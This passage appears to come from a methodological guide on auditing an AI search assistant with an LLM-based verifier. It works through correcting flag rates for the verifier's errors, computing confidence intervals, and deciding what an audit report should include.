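Labels can influence a verifier too. *Faithful or Fabricated?* kept pairs of summaries fixed and changed only the labels indicating what kind of system wrote them. Some labels were true, some swapped, and others were credible-looking badges that carried no information. An auditor can test a verifier the same way by attaching different model names to identical claims and checking whether its decisions change.

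### Correcting for the verifier's errors

Suppose an auditor saves 500 answers from a search assistant. The verifier flags 30 of them, or 6%, as containing at least one claim that a cited page contradicts. To measure the verifier's accuracy, people label 300 other answers, of which 100 contain a contradiction and 200 don't. The verifier flags 90 of the 100, so its sensitivity is 0.90. It wrongly flags 4 of the 200, so its specificity is 0.98.

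*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows how to derive the correction. Let θ be the true share of answers with a contradiction, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The share that the verifier flags consists of correct flags and false alarms:

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1) = (0.06 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1) ≈ 4.5%

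That is about 23 answers out of 500. The verifier probably caught 20 of them, missed 2 or 3, and raised about 10 false alarms.

The confidence interval has to include uncertainty about the verifier as well as about the 500 answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance. With n answers in the audit, m₁ labelled answers that contain a contradiction and m₀ that don't, the standard error is

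√[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The standard error here is √(0.000113 + 0.000089 + 0.000002) / 0.88, or about 1.6 percentage points, so the 95% interval is roughly 1.4% to 7.7%. The small-sample adjustment that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend changes the interval to 1.0% to 7.8%.

The audit is good evidence that contradictions occur, but their true rate could be from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 13. If we treated the verifier's measured error rates as exact, the interval would be misleadingly narrow, from 2.2% to 6.9%. Nearly half of the variance comes from the estimate of the verifier's specificity, which is based on only 4 false alarms. Any further human labelling should therefore go mainly to answers without contradictions.

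When the fault is rare, a small error in the specificity estimate can change the corrected rate substantially. If the true specificity were 0.94, false alarms alone could produce all 30 flags, and the corrected rate would be zero. When sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, the denominator is close to zero, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable.

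If the reported rate is per answer, the auditor also has to measure the verifier's errors per answer. Even with a specificity of 0.98 per claim, the verifier would have a 23% chance of raising at least one false alarm on an answer with 13 accurate claims, if its errors were independent.

A third of the human-labelled answers contain a contradiction, a far higher share than in the audit itself. The correction still works because it uses separate error rates for answers with and without a contradiction, but it assumes that those rates are the same in both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* makes the same point about reusing one set of labels for several models.

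The study of 14 judges shows how the correction can go wrong if this assumption fails. About 53% of its proposed answers were wrong, and judges who saw plain explanations rejected about 22% of the answers. Correcting that 22% with the error rates measured *without* explanations gives an estimate of −8% for the share of wrong answers. The verifier must therefore see the human-labelled answers in exactly the same form as the answers in the audit.

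The interval also assumes that the 500 answers are independent. If the auditor asked 100 questions five times each, the answers to each question would tend to share faults. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a similar problem when it used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were alike. It repeatedly drew random samples of whole papers, with all their comments, and recalculated the corrected rate for each sample. An auditor can do the same with questions, keeping all the answers to each question together.

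### What to report

A single rate can hide large differences between types of question. The invented audit might divide like this, using the same correction for each row:

| Questions | Answers | Flagged | Corrected rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One fact | 350 | 9 (2.6%) | 0.6% |
| Several facts combined | 150 | 21 (14.0%) | 13.6% |
| All | 500 | 30 (6.0%) | 4.5% |

The overall figure of 4.5% describes neither type well, and it would change with a different mix of questions. The verifier's weaknesses also matter more when the results are broken down by type. If the verifier's specificity were only 0.90 on questions that combine several facts, the corrected rate for that row would fall from 13.6% to 5%.

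Such differences occur in real verifiers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, tested seven judge models on different kinds of error. On a set of difficult comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall accuracy, 89.7%, compared with 80.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5. But when the worse answer left out an important qualification, Sonnet was right only 59.2% of the time, 11.3 points below Haiku. An auditor concerned about selective quotation might do better with Haiku, despite its lower overall accuracy.

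Small groups have wide confidence intervals, and comparing many groups will produce some differences by chance. *MRI-Eval* (2026) compared pairs of models in nine categories and multiplied each category's p-value by nine to allow for chance differences.

The audit report should give separate rates for self-contradictions, citation contradictions and unsupported claims, because a combined rate would count a missing link the same as a false verdict. It should also report early commitment and post-hoc justification separately, with the test used for each, because a count of contradictions doesn't measure either. Each rate should include the number of answers, the raw and corrected figures, the verifier's error rates and the number of pages the auditor couldn't open. Order-swap results should include how often answers disagreed within each order.

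The report should also give the exact model version and the audit dates, and list display order separately from generation order. For a model with hidden reasoning, the entry might be "display: verdict first; generation: hidden reasoning, then verdict, then explanation". For a search product that shows only the finished answer, the entry for generation order should be "unknown".
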